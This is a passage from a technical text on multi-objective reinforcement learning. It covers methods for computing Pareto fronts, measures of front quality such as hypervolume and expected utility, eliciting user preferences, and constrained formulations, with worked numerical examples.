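The solution is again to add memory, which requires one extra parameter for each objective. In the example, the agent can carry forward a weight for play, relative to work, that is multiplied by 0.5/0.9 each day. By the second day, play is worth about 0.28 instead of 0.5. Playing once more and then working is worth about 2.98, less than the 3.00 from starting work at once, so the agent keeps to its plan. The standard multi-objective model avoids the problem by giving all objectives the same discount factor, but a designer who combines separately built rewards should check that their discount factors match before adding them.

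## Computing a set of Pareto-optimal policies

If nobody can state the user's preferences before training, the designer needs to compute a set of policies for the user to choose from later. Some methods work from a complete description of the problem and return the exact Pareto front. Others learn by trial and error, usually with neural networks, and can't rule out that they have missed part of the front.

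### Searching a known model exactly

In a finite model where the agent may randomise, every corner of the polytope of reachable value vectors is the value of a deterministic policy. The front can therefore be found by evaluating every deterministic policy and checking which value vectors lie on the outer boundary, but this is only practical for tiny problems. With 8 states and 7 actions in each, there are already $7^8$, or about 5.8 million, deterministic policies.

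Li and colleagues found a much shorter route. Neighbouring corners of the front almost always belong to policies that take the same action in every state but one, so a search can go from corner to corner by changing one action at a time:

1. Pick any strictly positive weights and solve the resulting single-objective problem. The solution is a deterministic policy on the front.
2. Evaluate every policy that differs from it in one state. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions there are $|S|(|A|-1)$ of these neighbours, or 48 in the case above.
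3. Drop any neighbour that another neighbour dominates. Take the shape spanned by the current policy and the remaining neighbours, and find the edges and flat sides that meet at the current policy.
4. Keep the edges and sides that lie on the Pareto front, and put their corners in a queue.
5. Repeat from step 2 for each policy in the queue until none is left.

Step 4 tests whether an edge or side lies on the front by using the outward normal of each flat side, the vector that points straight out of it. An edge or side is on the front exactly when some non-negative combination of the normals of the flat sides meeting there has only positive entries. With those entries as weights, every point on the edge or side has the same, highest weighted sum, so no point can dominate any of them.

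In the small example, with A at (10, 0), B at (0, 10) and C at (4, 4), suppose the search starts from A. Its neighbours are B and C, and neither dominates the other. The three points form a triangle with two edges meeting at A. The edge from A to B has the outward normal (1, 1), so it is on the front, but the edge from A to C has the outward normal (−2, −3), so it is not. The search then moves to B, finds the same edge again and stops.

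The proof that one change is enough starts from the fact that every point on an edge comes from mixing the action probabilities of the policies at its two ends. If those policies differ in one state, the value vectors of the mixtures lie on a straight line. If they differ in more than one state, the value vectors trace a curve for almost all transition probabilities and rewards, but a polytope's edges are straight. The exceptions are exact coincidences. For example, if the agent starts in one of two identical rooms and has to choose between A and B in each, the ends of the front are "A in both rooms" and "B in both rooms", which differ in two states. Li and colleagues also prove that the front is connected, so the search reaches every corner.

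The search solves a single-objective problem only once, then repeats steps 2 to 4 once for each corner of the front. Evaluating a given policy takes much less computation than finding an optimal one. In tests with three objectives, 5 or 8 states and 5 to 7 actions, the search found every part of the front, while the running time of a brute-force method grew exponentially with the number of actions. These problems are far smaller than most real ones. The guarantee also requires an exactly known model and some chance of starting in every state. Li and colleagues leave the case where the model must be estimated, and errors in evaluating policies could distort the front, for future work.

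### Choosing which weights to try next

A designer who has no model can still train a separate policy for each of several sets of weights. Choosing the weights at random wastes many of these runs, as happened with the simulated dam. Optimistic Linear Support, a method from the 2010s, chooses each new set of weights where the possible improvement over the policies found so far is largest.

Suppose action C in the small example gave (7, 7) instead of (4, 4). Training with all the weight on task produces A, and training with all the weight on safety produces B. With a weight of $w$ on task, the better of these two policies scores $\max(10w, 10(1-w))$. This is lowest at $w = 0.5$, where both score 5, so the method trains there next and finds C, which scores 7. C ties with A at $w = 0.7$ and with B at $w = 0.3$, so the method trains at those two weights. Neither run finds a score above 7, and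 the method stops after five runs with a complete convex coverage set.

The method can safely stop because the best attainable score is a convex function of the weight. Between two neighbouring tested weights, the best known score follows a straight line. A convex function that meets a straight line at both ends can't rise above it in between, so no policy can score higher at those weights. This argument assumes that every training run finds an optimal policy for its weights. Deep reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this, and a poor run may make the method stop too early.

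Optimistic Linear Support is also slower than the exact search when the model is known. It must solve a single-objective problem at every step, and the computation needed to track candidate weights grows with the square of the number of corners. In a comparison by Li and colleagues with four objectives, its running time rose much faster than the exact search's as the number of states and actions increased.

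Like other methods based on weighted sums, it returns only corners. With two objectives, joining neighbouring corners by straight lines gives the rest of the front. With three or more, finding the corners doesn't identify which mixtures are Pareto-optimal. For example, suppose a one-step problem has three specialist actions that give (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10), and a balanced action that gives (5, 5, 5). Weighted sums find all four. But an even mixture of the first two specialists gives (5, 5, 0) on average, which the balanced action dominates. The only Pareto-optimal mixtures combine one specialist with the balanced action, so the front consists of three line segments that meet at (5, 5, 5).

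Sampling more weights doesn't reveal these segments. The segment between the first specialist and the balanced action is optimal only when the first weight is exactly one half, which practically never happens with randomly drawn weights. The test in the exact search does find this segment. The two flat sides that meet there have outward normals (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Each normal contains a zero, but their sum, (2, 1, 1), has only positive entries.

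### One network for every trade-off

Training a separate policy for each set of weights wastes experience, because much of what an agent learns for one trade-off is useful for others. Many researchers have therefore trained a single network that takes the weights as an extra input. Envelope Q-learning, a well-known example from 2019, estimates the vector of total rewards that will follow each action, given the weights. When it updates the estimate for one set of weights, it compares continuations learned for that set and for others, and uses the one that scores best under that set.

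Envelope Q-learning assumes linear preferences, so it can miss deterministic policies that no weighted sum selects. In Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test of this, a submarine looks for treasure while trying to save fuel, and deeper treasures are worth more. The Pareto front is concave and has ten points. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) reports that the front envelope Q-learning found had an average error of 28.6, measured at the worst-covered point. Two methods described below, which don't use weighted sums, had an error of 0.

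A second difficulty is that neighbouring weights can have very different optimal policies, as on either side of 0.5 in the small example. A network's output usually changes gradually with its input, so near 0.5 it is likely to blend two policies that may have little in common. At exactly 0.5, all points on the edge tie, so the network has no definite target to learn.

For finite models, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, solve both parts of this problem by replacing the weighted sum with the smooth Chebyshev rule from the previous section. They prove that each set of positive weights then has exactly one best value vector, that this vector is on the front, and that every point on the front is best for some weights. The best vector also moves at a limited rate as the weights change, as long as every weight stays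 above some fixed minimum. In the small example, with a utopia point of (10, 10), scores on their original scale and a smoothing parameter of 1, the best policy picks A with probability

$$p_A = w + 0.1 \ln\frac{w}{1-w},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Raising $w$ from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the average task score from 4.86 to 5.14. With a weighted sum it would jump from 0 to 10.

Their algorithm works in rounds. It measures the policy's current average returns and calculates how much the smooth Chebyshev score would gain from a little more of each objective. These gains serve as temporary weights for an ordinary reward. It then improves the policy on that reward, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy:

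$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \ \propto\ \pi_k(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(Q_{k+1}(s,a)/\alpha\big).$$

Here $Q_{k+1}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ under the temporary reward and the penalty, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. After $k$ rounds, the policy's score is at most a constant divided by $k$ below the best possible score.

The proof covers finite models and exact calculations. Kubo and colleagues offer no theory for the neural-network version, which they tested on eight tasks with discrete actions. Among six methods, two of them their own, the neural-network version had an average rank of 1.75 on hypervolume, the volume of outcomes that the computed policies dominate, compared with 3.75 for the best earlier method. On expected utility, the ranks were 3.12 and 3.38, a difference well within the margin of error. For continuous actions, they found the full update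 hard to run stably and tested a simplified version. Among methods that don't learn a model of the environment, the simplified version tied for first on hypervolume with an earlier method.

A network can also take the desired outcome as input instead of weights. In *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022) do this by treating reinforcement learning as classification. After each episode, their program records the state, the action, the number of steps left and the rewards that followed for every step. The network learns to predict the action from the other three. To use it, someone specifies a target return for each objective and a number of steps, and the program subtracts rewards from the target as they arrive. To explore, the program picks an undominated return from its records, raises one objective by a random amount up to one standard deviation, and tries to reach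 the new target. It also keeps its records spread out by discarding episodes whose returns are dominated or close to many others.

This method can find points on concave parts of the front, and it recovered all ten points of Deep Sea Treasure. But Röpke and colleagues note that it is designed for deterministic environments and has no theoretical guarantee. If a reckless action once led to a high return by luck, it is recorded as the way to get a high return.

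### Maximising one objective with floors under the others

Solving constrained problems can also help to compute a front. The designer sets a minimum for every objective but one, maximises the remaining one, and then changes the minimums to look for the next policy.

*Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to fill gaps in the front. Its method, C-MORL, first trains a handful of policies with fixed weights. It then selects the policies in the sparsest parts of the front and extends each one in several directions, raising one objective while keeping the others above a fixed share of their latest values, such as 90%. In the small example, a mixture scoring (5, 5) would move to (5.5, 4.5), then to (5.95, 4.05), and so on towards A. As written, the rule needs positive returns, because 90% of −10 is −9, which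 sets the floor above the current value.

Liu and colleagues prove that the solution of each constrained problem is on the front if the floors are high enough compared with the policies already found and no other policy ties on the objective being maximised. For example, (6, 4) and (6, 5) both maximise task when safety must be at least 4, but the second dominates the first. Liu and colleagues consider their condition too strict and say that checking it takes too much computation in practice. The 90% rule doesn't have the same guarantee.

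They tested C-MORL on ten simulated tasks, including a lunar lander with four objectives, a fruit-tree task with six and the heating of a building with nine. They compared it with six earlier methods, although only two of these ran on the three tasks with discrete actions. C-MORL had the highest average hypervolume on all ten tasks and the highest expected utility on nine. Some of the margins were very small, as these hypervolumes show (the units differ between tasks):

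| Task | Objectives | C-MORL | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 3 | 2.29 ± 0.01 | 1.94 ± 0.05 |
| Four-legged robot | 2 | 3.13 ± 0.20 | 3.10 ± 0.25 |
| Fruit tree | 6 | 3.67 ± 0.14 | 3.66 ± 0.23 |
| Building heating | 9 | 7.93 ± 0.07 | 7.28 ± 0.57 |

On the nine-objective task, three of the five earlier methods failed to finish within 100 hours. C-MORL did less well when Kubo and colleagues used it as a baseline. They tested it on eight discrete tasks, with four times as many training steps as Liu and colleagues had used for such tasks. Its average rank on hypervolume was 4.12 out of six, about the same as a plain weighted sum. Rankings seem to depend heavily on the tasks, training budget and tuning.

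Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), by Röpke and colleagues, uses minimum values for the objectives to work out which parts of the front are still missing. It starts with a box that contains the whole front. At each step, it picks a point in the box and looks for a policy that beats this point on every objective. If it finds one that is on the front, it can discard everything the new policy dominates and everything better than the new policy on all objectives, since nothing there is attainable. If no policy beats the point, it can discard everything better than the point on every objective. The corners of the remaining region can be used to bound how far any undiscovered policy on the front is from those already found.

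In the small example, suppose the agent must choose a single action. IPRO begins by maximising each objective separately, which gives A and B.

| Search for a policy with | Result | Largest possible error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A and B | 10 |
| task above 0, safety above 0 | C | 4 |
| task above 4, safety above 0 | none | 4 |
| task above 0, safety above 4 | none | 0 |

Three searches find C, which no weighted sum can select, and prove that nothing else is on the front.

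Röpke and colleagues prove that IPRO reaches any chosen tolerance above zero in a finite number of steps, for any class of policies. At a tolerance of zero, it converges to the exact front with probability one. Both results assume a solver that finds a suitable policy whenever one exists. Such a solver can treat the point's coordinates as minimum values for the objectives and maximise the sum of all the objectives. This avoids the problem with ties, because any policy that dominated the result would also meet these minimums and have a larger sum.

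How realistic this assumption is depends on the problem. If the model is finite and known and the agent may randomise, the solver can find the policy in polynomial time. If the policy must be deterministic, the task is NP-hard. With neural networks, there is no guarantee that the solver will find the policy, and IPRO can't distinguish a failed training run from proof that no suitable policy exists. Its procedure for correcting such mistakes starts only if a later run finds a policy that contradicts an earlier result.

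In experiments, IPRO found the whole Deep Sea Treasure front in every run with two of three standard training algorithms. On a mining task with three objectives, designed to suit weighted sums, envelope Q-learning came closer to the front, with an error of 0.42 against 0.54 for the best version of IPRO. On a robot arm task with four objectives, the best version of IPRO had an error of 2.84 and the best rival 8.5, but another version of IPRO had 15.0, so its performance depended heavily on the training algorithm. IPRO tended to need more training data than its rivals because it learns one policy at a time. The errors are measured against an estimated front, made by combining the results of all the methods, so they don't account for policies that every method missed.

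### Starting from existing policies or data

Often someone has already trained a policy for one objective and wants to consider other objectives only after seeing how it behaves. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, 2026) introduces MAPEX, a method that reuses such specialist policies, their stored experience and their critics (the networks that estimate future rewards). MAPEX finds a wide gap in the front and computes objective weights that point to the middle of the gap. It then draws experience from each specialist in proportion to the weights and trains a new policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more influence to actions that the critics rate highly under those weights.

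On a simulated hopping robot, MAPEX matched the hypervolume of an evolutionary method that started from the same specialists, using about a thousandth as much new data. When all methods had the same total budget, including the training of specialists, MAPEX had the highest hypervolume on none of five tasks. On a two-legged walker, it reached less than half the best score (3.1 million against 6.5 million). It is therefore most useful when the specialists already exist. It can't produce skills that are absent from the stored experience, and Thakar and colleagues tested it only with two objectives. They expect it to fail when the specialists behave in unrelated ways, such as a humanoid that walks for one objective and crawls for the other.

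*Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a system in stages, as developers train large language models. The system learns first from a large and noisy collection of recorded robot movements, then from the least dominated recordings in it, and finally from a few examples of a new preference or a new robot. Its inputs include numerical weights and short text instructions. It had a higher hypervolume than the leading earlier method, MODULI, in 30 of 36 comparisons, but the median gain was only 1%. The measured gaps between neighbouring policies shrank by a median of 29%. The system therefore mostly fills in the front and pushes it outward only slightly, which makes sense because the quality of the recordings limits how good its policies can be.

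The more novel result concerns transfer to a new task. Yang and colleagues trained the system on five robot tasks, then adapted it to a sixth with 1,000 training updates, and it did better than both a system trained from scratch and an adapted version of MODULI. They acknowledge that they can't yet say whether it had learned something general about trade-offs or simply benefited from training on many robot movements.

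### More objectives, many more policies

With $d$ conflicting objectives, the front can have up to $d-1$ dimensions. It is at most a curve for two objectives and a surface for three, so the number of policies needed to cover it at a given spacing can grow exponentially. The bound that Röpke and colleagues prove for IPRO shows how fast. If the range of every objective is $k$ times the tolerance, IPRO needs at most

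$$k^d - (k-1)^d$$

steps, each of which means solving a constrained problem. For a tolerance of one tenth of the range ($k = 10$), this gives:

| Objectives | Maximum number of steps |
|---|---|
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 271 |
| 4 | 3,439 |
| 6 | 468,559 |
| 9 | 612,579,511 |

These are worst cases, and many fronts are simpler. The three-objective example with a balanced action has a front made of three line segments, which takes far fewer policies to cover than a surface. But methods that train a separate policy for each direction run into this growth in practice. Reymond and colleagues tested their conditioned network on grid worlds with two to nine objectives, where they could calculate the true front. One of the methods they compared it with trained separate policies, and they had to leave it out above five objectives because it needed too much computation. A single network avoids storing many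 policies, but it still has to learn how to reach all parts of the front, and the data may not cover them. Yang and colleagues point out that sampling 100 points along each of $n$ objectives takes $100^n$ samples.

Liu and colleagues report that C-MORL's running time grows linearly with the number of objectives. This holds if the number of rounds and the number of policies extended in each round stay fixed, but then the same number of extensions has to cover a much larger front as objectives are added. Consistent with this, C-MORL had the highest hypervolume in their nine-objective results, but its policies were more than twice as sparse as those of one earlier method by the usual measure of spacing.

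Knowing something about the user's preferences can reduce the computation far more. If the user can rule out the lower half of the range on each of nine objectives before the search begins, $k$ drops from 10 to 5 at the same tolerance, and the bound for IPRO falls from about 613 million steps to 1.7 million.

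## Checking a computed front and choosing one policy from it

Once a designer has computed a set of policies, someone still has to judge how good the set is and choose one policy to run.

### What the quality measures reward

The most common measure is hypervolume, the volume of outcomes that the policies in a set dominate. The volume needs a lower boundary, so the researcher first picks a reference point $\mathbf{q}$ that is no better than any of the policies on any objective. For a set of policies $S$,

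$$HV(S,\mathbf{q}) = \text{volume of} \bigcup_{\pi \in S} [q_1, V_1^{\pi}] \times \dots \times [q_d, V_d^{\pi}] .$$

In the example, A gives task and safety scores of (10, 0), B gives (0, 10) and C gives (4, 4), and the agent must choose a single action. With the reference point at (−1, −1), B dominates a strip 1 wide and 11 high, C adds a block 4 wide and 5 high, and A adds a strip 6 wide and 1 high, for a total area of 37. Removing C reduces this area by 16 and removing A reduces it by 6, so C looks more valuable. If the reference point moves to (−10, −10), removing C still reduces the area by 16, but removing A reduces it by 60, so A looks more valuable.

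The ranking reverses because A is at the end of the front. The area that only C dominates is the square between (0, 0) and (4, 4) wherever the reference point is, but the area that only A dominates extends to the reference point and grows as that point moves away. A more distant reference point therefore favours methods that find extreme policies over methods that fill in the middle. Hayes and colleagues point out that the choice of reference point can be arbitrary, and that one extreme policy can raise the hypervolume a lot even if no user wants it.

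Two other common measures give different verdicts on the same policies:

| Policies in the set | Hypervolume from (−1, −1) | Hypervolume from (−10, −10) | Expected utility | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 37 | 316 | 7.5 | 52 |
| A, B | 21 | 300 | 7.5 | 200 |
| B, C | 31 | 256 | 5.8 | 52 |

Expected utility imagines many users, each of whom picks a favourite from the set, and averages how satisfied they are:

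$$EU(S) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\max_{\pi \in S} u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi})\Big].$$

The table averages over users with linear preferences whose weights are spread evenly between task and safety. C adds nothing for these users, because it always scores 4 and the better of A and B always scores at least 5. A user who cares only about the worse of the two scores would get 4 from C and 0 from A or B, but the average includes no such users. The average can also hide a large loss for a few people. Dropping A lowers the average score by 1.7, but it lowers the score of a user who cares only about the task by 6. Hayes and colleagues therefore describe a companion measure, the largest loss that any user under consideration would suffer.

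They prefer these utility-based measures because a gain in hypervolume has no clear meaning for a user. In their dam simulation, one training iteration almost doubled expected utility but raised hypervolume by only 30%. The two increases aren't strictly comparable, since the first depends on where the utility scale places zero and the second on the reference point used to compute hypervolume.

Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring policies, and lower is better. For each objective, the researcher sorts the values in the set, squares the gaps between neighbours and adds the squares. Sparsity is the total over all objectives divided by one less than the number of policies. In the table, losing A removes one end of the front but leaves sparsity unchanged at 52. Three nearly identical policies close to (4, 4) would score almost 0.

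A dense set of policies can also be a poor one. *UCB-driven Utility Function Search for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Agapitos and colleagues, 2024) compares its method with PGMORL, an earlier method that stores every policy that improves its front. On a hopping robot with two objectives, PGMORL stored 206 policies and reached a hypervolume of 2.4 million. The newer method reached 80.7 million with 30 policies, each covering a range of weights. It chooses its training weights to raise hypervolume, so hypervolume is the measure on which it should do best.

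Hypervolume is also misleading if the agent may randomise between policies. A and B are then enough, because mixing them gives the whole front. Adding C still raises the hypervolume from 21 to 37, even though no user who judges policies by their average returns would choose it.

### Comparing with a front nobody knows

The true front has the highest possible hypervolume, so it would provide an absolute standard for judging a computed front. For a small, fully known model, the exact search by Li and colleagues can compute it. Researchers also know the true front for many simple test problems, such as grid worlds, but not for the simulated robots on which they test most new methods. For those robots, they usually treat the pooled results of all the methods as the true front, as Röpke and colleagues did when testing IPRO, so they can't detect a shortfall that every method shares.

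Liu and colleagues knew that one competing method had missed the upper-left part of the front for a four-legged robot because their own method had found policies there. If every method in a comparison used weighted sums on the small example with a single fixed action, they would all find A and B and get a perfect score, and nobody would notice that C was missing.

The value vectors may also be wrong, because in reinforcement learning they are estimates, often from a neural network, and can be noisy or biased. Hayes and colleagues warn that a user may then overlook the best policy and get less than expected from the one chosen. Keeping only undominated policies makes this worse, because policies with overestimated values are more likely to be kept than those with underestimated values. Hayes and colleagues recommend evaluating every policy again, separately and thoroughly, before anyone chooses.

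### Fronts under changed conditions

Most tests use the same environment for training and evaluation. In *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) tested eight algorithms in six domains while varying conditions such as gravity, friction, body weight and maze layout. They changed the conditions after every training episode, then evaluated the agents on a fixed set of conditions, often at the edges of the training range.

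For each test condition, they built a reference front from specialist agents trained only there. They rescaled each objective so that the reference front ran from 0 to 1, and divided the agent's hypervolume by that of the reference front. A score of 1 means that the agent matched the specialists. The best algorithm in each domain scored as follows, averaged over the middle half of the results:

| Domain | Best score |
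|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.66 |
| Hopping robot | 0.56 |
| Humanoid robot | 0.41 |
| Grid with lava | 0.37 |
| Running robot | 0.28 |
| Super Mario Bros | 0.07 |

These agents had met varied conditions during training. The only environment that Teoh and colleagues kept out of training entirely was one stage of Super Mario Bros, and the agents' scores there were negligible. Even a moderate score can overstate an agent's ability. In one layout of the lava grid, the best algorithm's agent moved at random and happened to pass over the goals, while a specialist took the best routes.

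The size of the shortfall depends on the measure. The best agents scored 0.47 on expected utility in Super Mario Bros, far better than on hypervolume, but only 0.06 in the lava grid. Rescaling also puts the reference point at the worst values on the reference front, so the two ends of a two-objective front add no hypervolume. In the small example, C alone would get a perfect score. The effect is much smaller on a densely covered front.

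Teoh and colleagues trace part of the problem to the way many algorithms store policies. These algorithms keep a policy only if no other has dominated it, regardless of how hard the conditions were. A driving policy that scores (8, 8) on a dry road would displace one that scores (3, 3) on ice, even if the first would crash on ice.

The same experiments also support using fronts. On the hopping robot, several multi-objective agents beat a single-objective agent on the reward it had been trained to maximise. The best policy on normal ground leaned forward and the best on a slippery floor stayed upright, whereas the single-objective agent had learned one behaviour for all conditions. But Teoh and colleagues picked the best policy for each environment after seeing the results, and in use somebody would have to know which one to pick.

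### The Pareto criterion does not choose

The Pareto criterion removes dominated policies but doesn't rank the rest. In the small example with random choice, (10, 0) and (5, 5) are both Pareto-optimal, even though the first scores zero on safety. A policy that scored (10.1, −1000) would also be on the front, because no other policy scores as high on the task. A policy that scores higher than all others on one objective is always on the front, however badly it does on the other objectives.

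Pareto dominance also removes fewer options as the number of objectives grows. If each option's scores on the $d$ objectives are random and independent of one another, one option dominates a given other option with probability $(1/2)^d$, which is 1 in 4 for two objectives and 1 in 2,048 for eleven.

To find how many of $n$ options survive, sort them from best to worst on one objective. Only the $k-1$ options ahead of it can dominate the option in place $k$, and only by beating it on all the remaining objectives. It therefore survives if it is undominated among the first $k$ on those $d-1$ objectives. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of survivors,

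$$N(n,d) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{N(k,d-1)}{k}, \qquad N(k,1) = 1 .$$

For 256 options this gives:

| Objectives | Expected number undominated | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2% |
| 3 | 20 | 8% |
| 5 | 77 | 30% |
| 8 | 184 | 72% |
| 11 | 238 | 93% |

Objectives in real problems are rarely independent. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) worked with the city of Amsterdam on traffic control in one of its busiest areas. They simulated 256 settings and scored them on 11 objectives, which measured delays and queues for different directions and kinds of traffic. Removing the dominated settings left 75, about as many as five independent objectives would leave, presumably because delays and queues tend to rise and fall together. A traffic planner would still have to choose among 75 settings, each with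 11 scores.

Supporters of Pareto methods reply that the purpose of a front is to leave the choice open. The engineer no longer makes the decision, which answers one of the complaints about hand-built rewards. Wind farm operators, for example, balance power against wear on the turbines, often with weights set from experience. Hayes and colleagues would rather let them examine a range of control strategies, from those that limit wear to those that maximise power. The right choice may also change over time. Yang and colleagues mention a robot that should move fast when it has plenty of energy and carefully when it does not.

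Letting a person choose from the front works well when that person has the authority to decide and the time to understand the options. It works less well when the system must act without anyone choosing, or when the people affected disagree. Those cases need a rule that ranks the objectives or shares fairly between them, which the Pareto criterion doesn't supply. Even when the right person is available, the result depends heavily on how well people can choose from a front.

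### Inspecting the options

With two objectives, a user can pick a point from a plot of the front, but the plot shows only the objectives that someone thought to define. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Deep Sea Treasure in which some treasures lie to the left and others to the right. Neighbouring policies on the front can send the submarine in opposite directions, which the plot does not show. If the submarine were a naval vessel and one side belonged to another country, the direction could matter far more than a slightly better treasure.

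Mone and colleagues propose an automatic check for such cases. They record 50 runs of each policy, use a neural network to turn each run into a list of numbers describing its behaviour, and average the lists for each policy. The program then flags pairs of policies that are close together on the front but far apart in behaviour, so that a person can inspect them. The program can't determine whether a difference matters, because that depends on preferences missing from the objectives.

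### Asking the user to compare

When there are too many options to inspect, a program can ask questions and build a model of the user's utility function. Zintgraf and colleagues ask for comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two options they prefer than to give each a score. Their program allows for inconsistent answers by assuming that the user prefers $\mathbf{v}$ to $\mathbf{v}'$ with probability

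$$P(\mathbf{v} \succ \mathbf{v}') = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u(\mathbf{v}) - u(\mathbf{v}')}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise in the user's judgement. If the difference in utility equals $\sigma$, the user picks the better option about 76% of the time.

The program fits a Gaussian process to the answers. This statistical model estimates the utility of every value vector and how uncertain each estimate is. The next question presents the option with the largest expected improvement over the best one so far. The program shows only attainable options, since impossible ones could raise false hopes. It also adds artificial comparisons in which every option loses to an ideal one and beats a worst one, to reflect the fact that more of any objective is better.

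Zintgraf and colleagues tested several ways of asking users about their preferences. In the pairwise version, the user compares the latest winner with a new option. In the ranking version, the user inserts each new option into an ordered list. With simulated users and five objectives, ranking found better options with fewer questions than the pairwise version. Fifty people then tried the system on job offers that differed in salary, probation period and days of working from home. In one minute they answered about 15 pairwise questions or 8 to 10 ranking questions. They did about equally well with either, and most preferred ranking. However, they were acting out a written description of someone else's preferences, so the study shows that people can express a given preference but gives little evidence of how well they discover their own.

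Two of Amsterdam's traffic experts used the system to choose among the 75 remaining settings. They arrived at the same setting after 8 and 12 ranking questions, but at different settings after 22 and 20 pairwise questions. The agreement with ranking is encouraging, but there were only two experts, and nobody could check whether the setting they agreed on was the best for either of them.

### Narrowing the search during training

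Both approaches begin after training has finished, when the designer has already paid for many policies that the user doesn't want. Zeng (2025), in *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, asks the user during training instead. After each round, the user picks a favourite $\mathbf{z}$ from the current front. In the next round, the program trains only policies whose value on every objective $i$ is at least

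$$z_i - \delta\sqrt{|z_i|},$$

where $\delta$ sets how much room is left for exploration. With $\delta = 0.5$, a user who picks (4, 9) sets minimums of 3 and 7.5.

Zeng tested the method with simulated users who always picked the policy closest to a fixed target. The table shows how many of five training runs failed to reach the target within the time limit, with and without the users' guidance.

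| Task | Target | Failed with guidance | Failed without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | balanced | 0 | 0 |
| Car climbing a hill | short time | 0 | 5 |
| Car climbing a hill | low fuel use | 0 | 2 |
| Running robot | balanced | 2 | 0 |
| Running robot | high speed | 4 | 1 |
| Running robot | low effort | 0 | 4 |

Guidance helped with three of the four lopsided targets, where it stopped the program from spending time on the wrong end of the front. It was worse for the balanced targets. Even on the hill, where both versions always succeeded, the guided one needed 2.4 million steps on average, compared with 2.0 million for the unguided one. On the running robot, the guided search often got stuck because the minimums ruled out policies that looked worse at first but could have led to better ones. The simulated user then picked the same policy round after round. Zeng didn't test the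 method with real people, who might notice the lack of progress and choose differently, but might also tire of answering questions during a long training run.

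## Stating objectives as constraints

If a user already knows what level is enough on every objective but one, the designer can set those levels as thresholds and maximise the remaining objective. The user then doesn't need a whole Pareto front to choose from.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an agent that has to cross a grid by one of two bridges, where the shorter route uses an unsafe bridge. A designer using a penalty would have to find out by trial and error how large it must be to make the agent rarely cross the unsafe bridge. With a constraint, the designer can require the agent to avoid that bridge with a probability of 99%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on a simulated humanoid robot that had to squat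 without letting its base drop below 0.4 metres. A penalty with a well-chosen weight worked about as well as their constrained method, but the right weight varied greatly between tasks, and the researchers saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

Thresholds on discounted totals depend on the discount factor. Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 1 for each step in a danger zone and should spend at most 1% of its time there. If it spends a steady 1% of its time there, its expected discounted cost is $0.01/(1-\gamma)$, so the limit should be 1 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and 10 when $\gamma = 0.999$. Even with the limit adjusted, discounting gives early steps more weight than late ones.

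A designer can require the value vector to lie in a convex set instead of setting a separate minimum for each objective. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) allows any such set, and uses this approach to make an agent spread its visits almost evenly over a grid while limiting its path length and its risk of hitting a rock.

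### The linear programme

The constrained problem looks hard because the expected reward is not a concave function of the action probabilities, so a method that improves the policy step by step can get stuck. For a finite, known model, the difficulty disappears if the designer solves for the occupancy measure $\rho(s,a)$ instead of the policy:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\rho \geq 0}\quad & \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r_1(s,a)\\
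\text{subject to}\quad & \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r_i(s,a) \geq c_i \quad \text{for } i = 2,\dots,d,\\
& \sum_a \rho(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s,a,s')\,\rho(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s'.
\end{aligned}$$

The last line repeats the balance equations that every occupancy measure satisfies. Everything here is linear in $\rho$, so standard software can find the best solution in polynomial time. The policy then follows from the shares of time in each state:

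$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}.$$

The linear programme also explains why an agent needs so little randomness. If a linear programme has an optimal solution, it has one with no more non-zero variables than constraints, not counting the non-negativity constraints. This one has $|S|$ balance equations and $d-1$ thresholds. An agent that visits every state needs at least one action in each, which leaves at most $d-1$ extra actions across all states.

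In the small example, where A gives task and safety scores of (10, 0), B gives (0, 10) and C gives (4, 4), the shares are the probabilities of the three actions. If safety must be at least 4, the programme is to maximise $10p_A + 4p_C$ subject to $10p_B + 4p_C \geq 4$ and $p_A + p_B + p_C = 1$. The solution is the mixture from the first section, which chooses A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4 and has a task score of 6.

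### Prices in place of thresholds

Most real problems are too large for the linear programme, or their transition probabilities are unknown. The Lagrangian replaces each threshold with a price $\lambda_i \geq 0$, the Lagrange multiplier:

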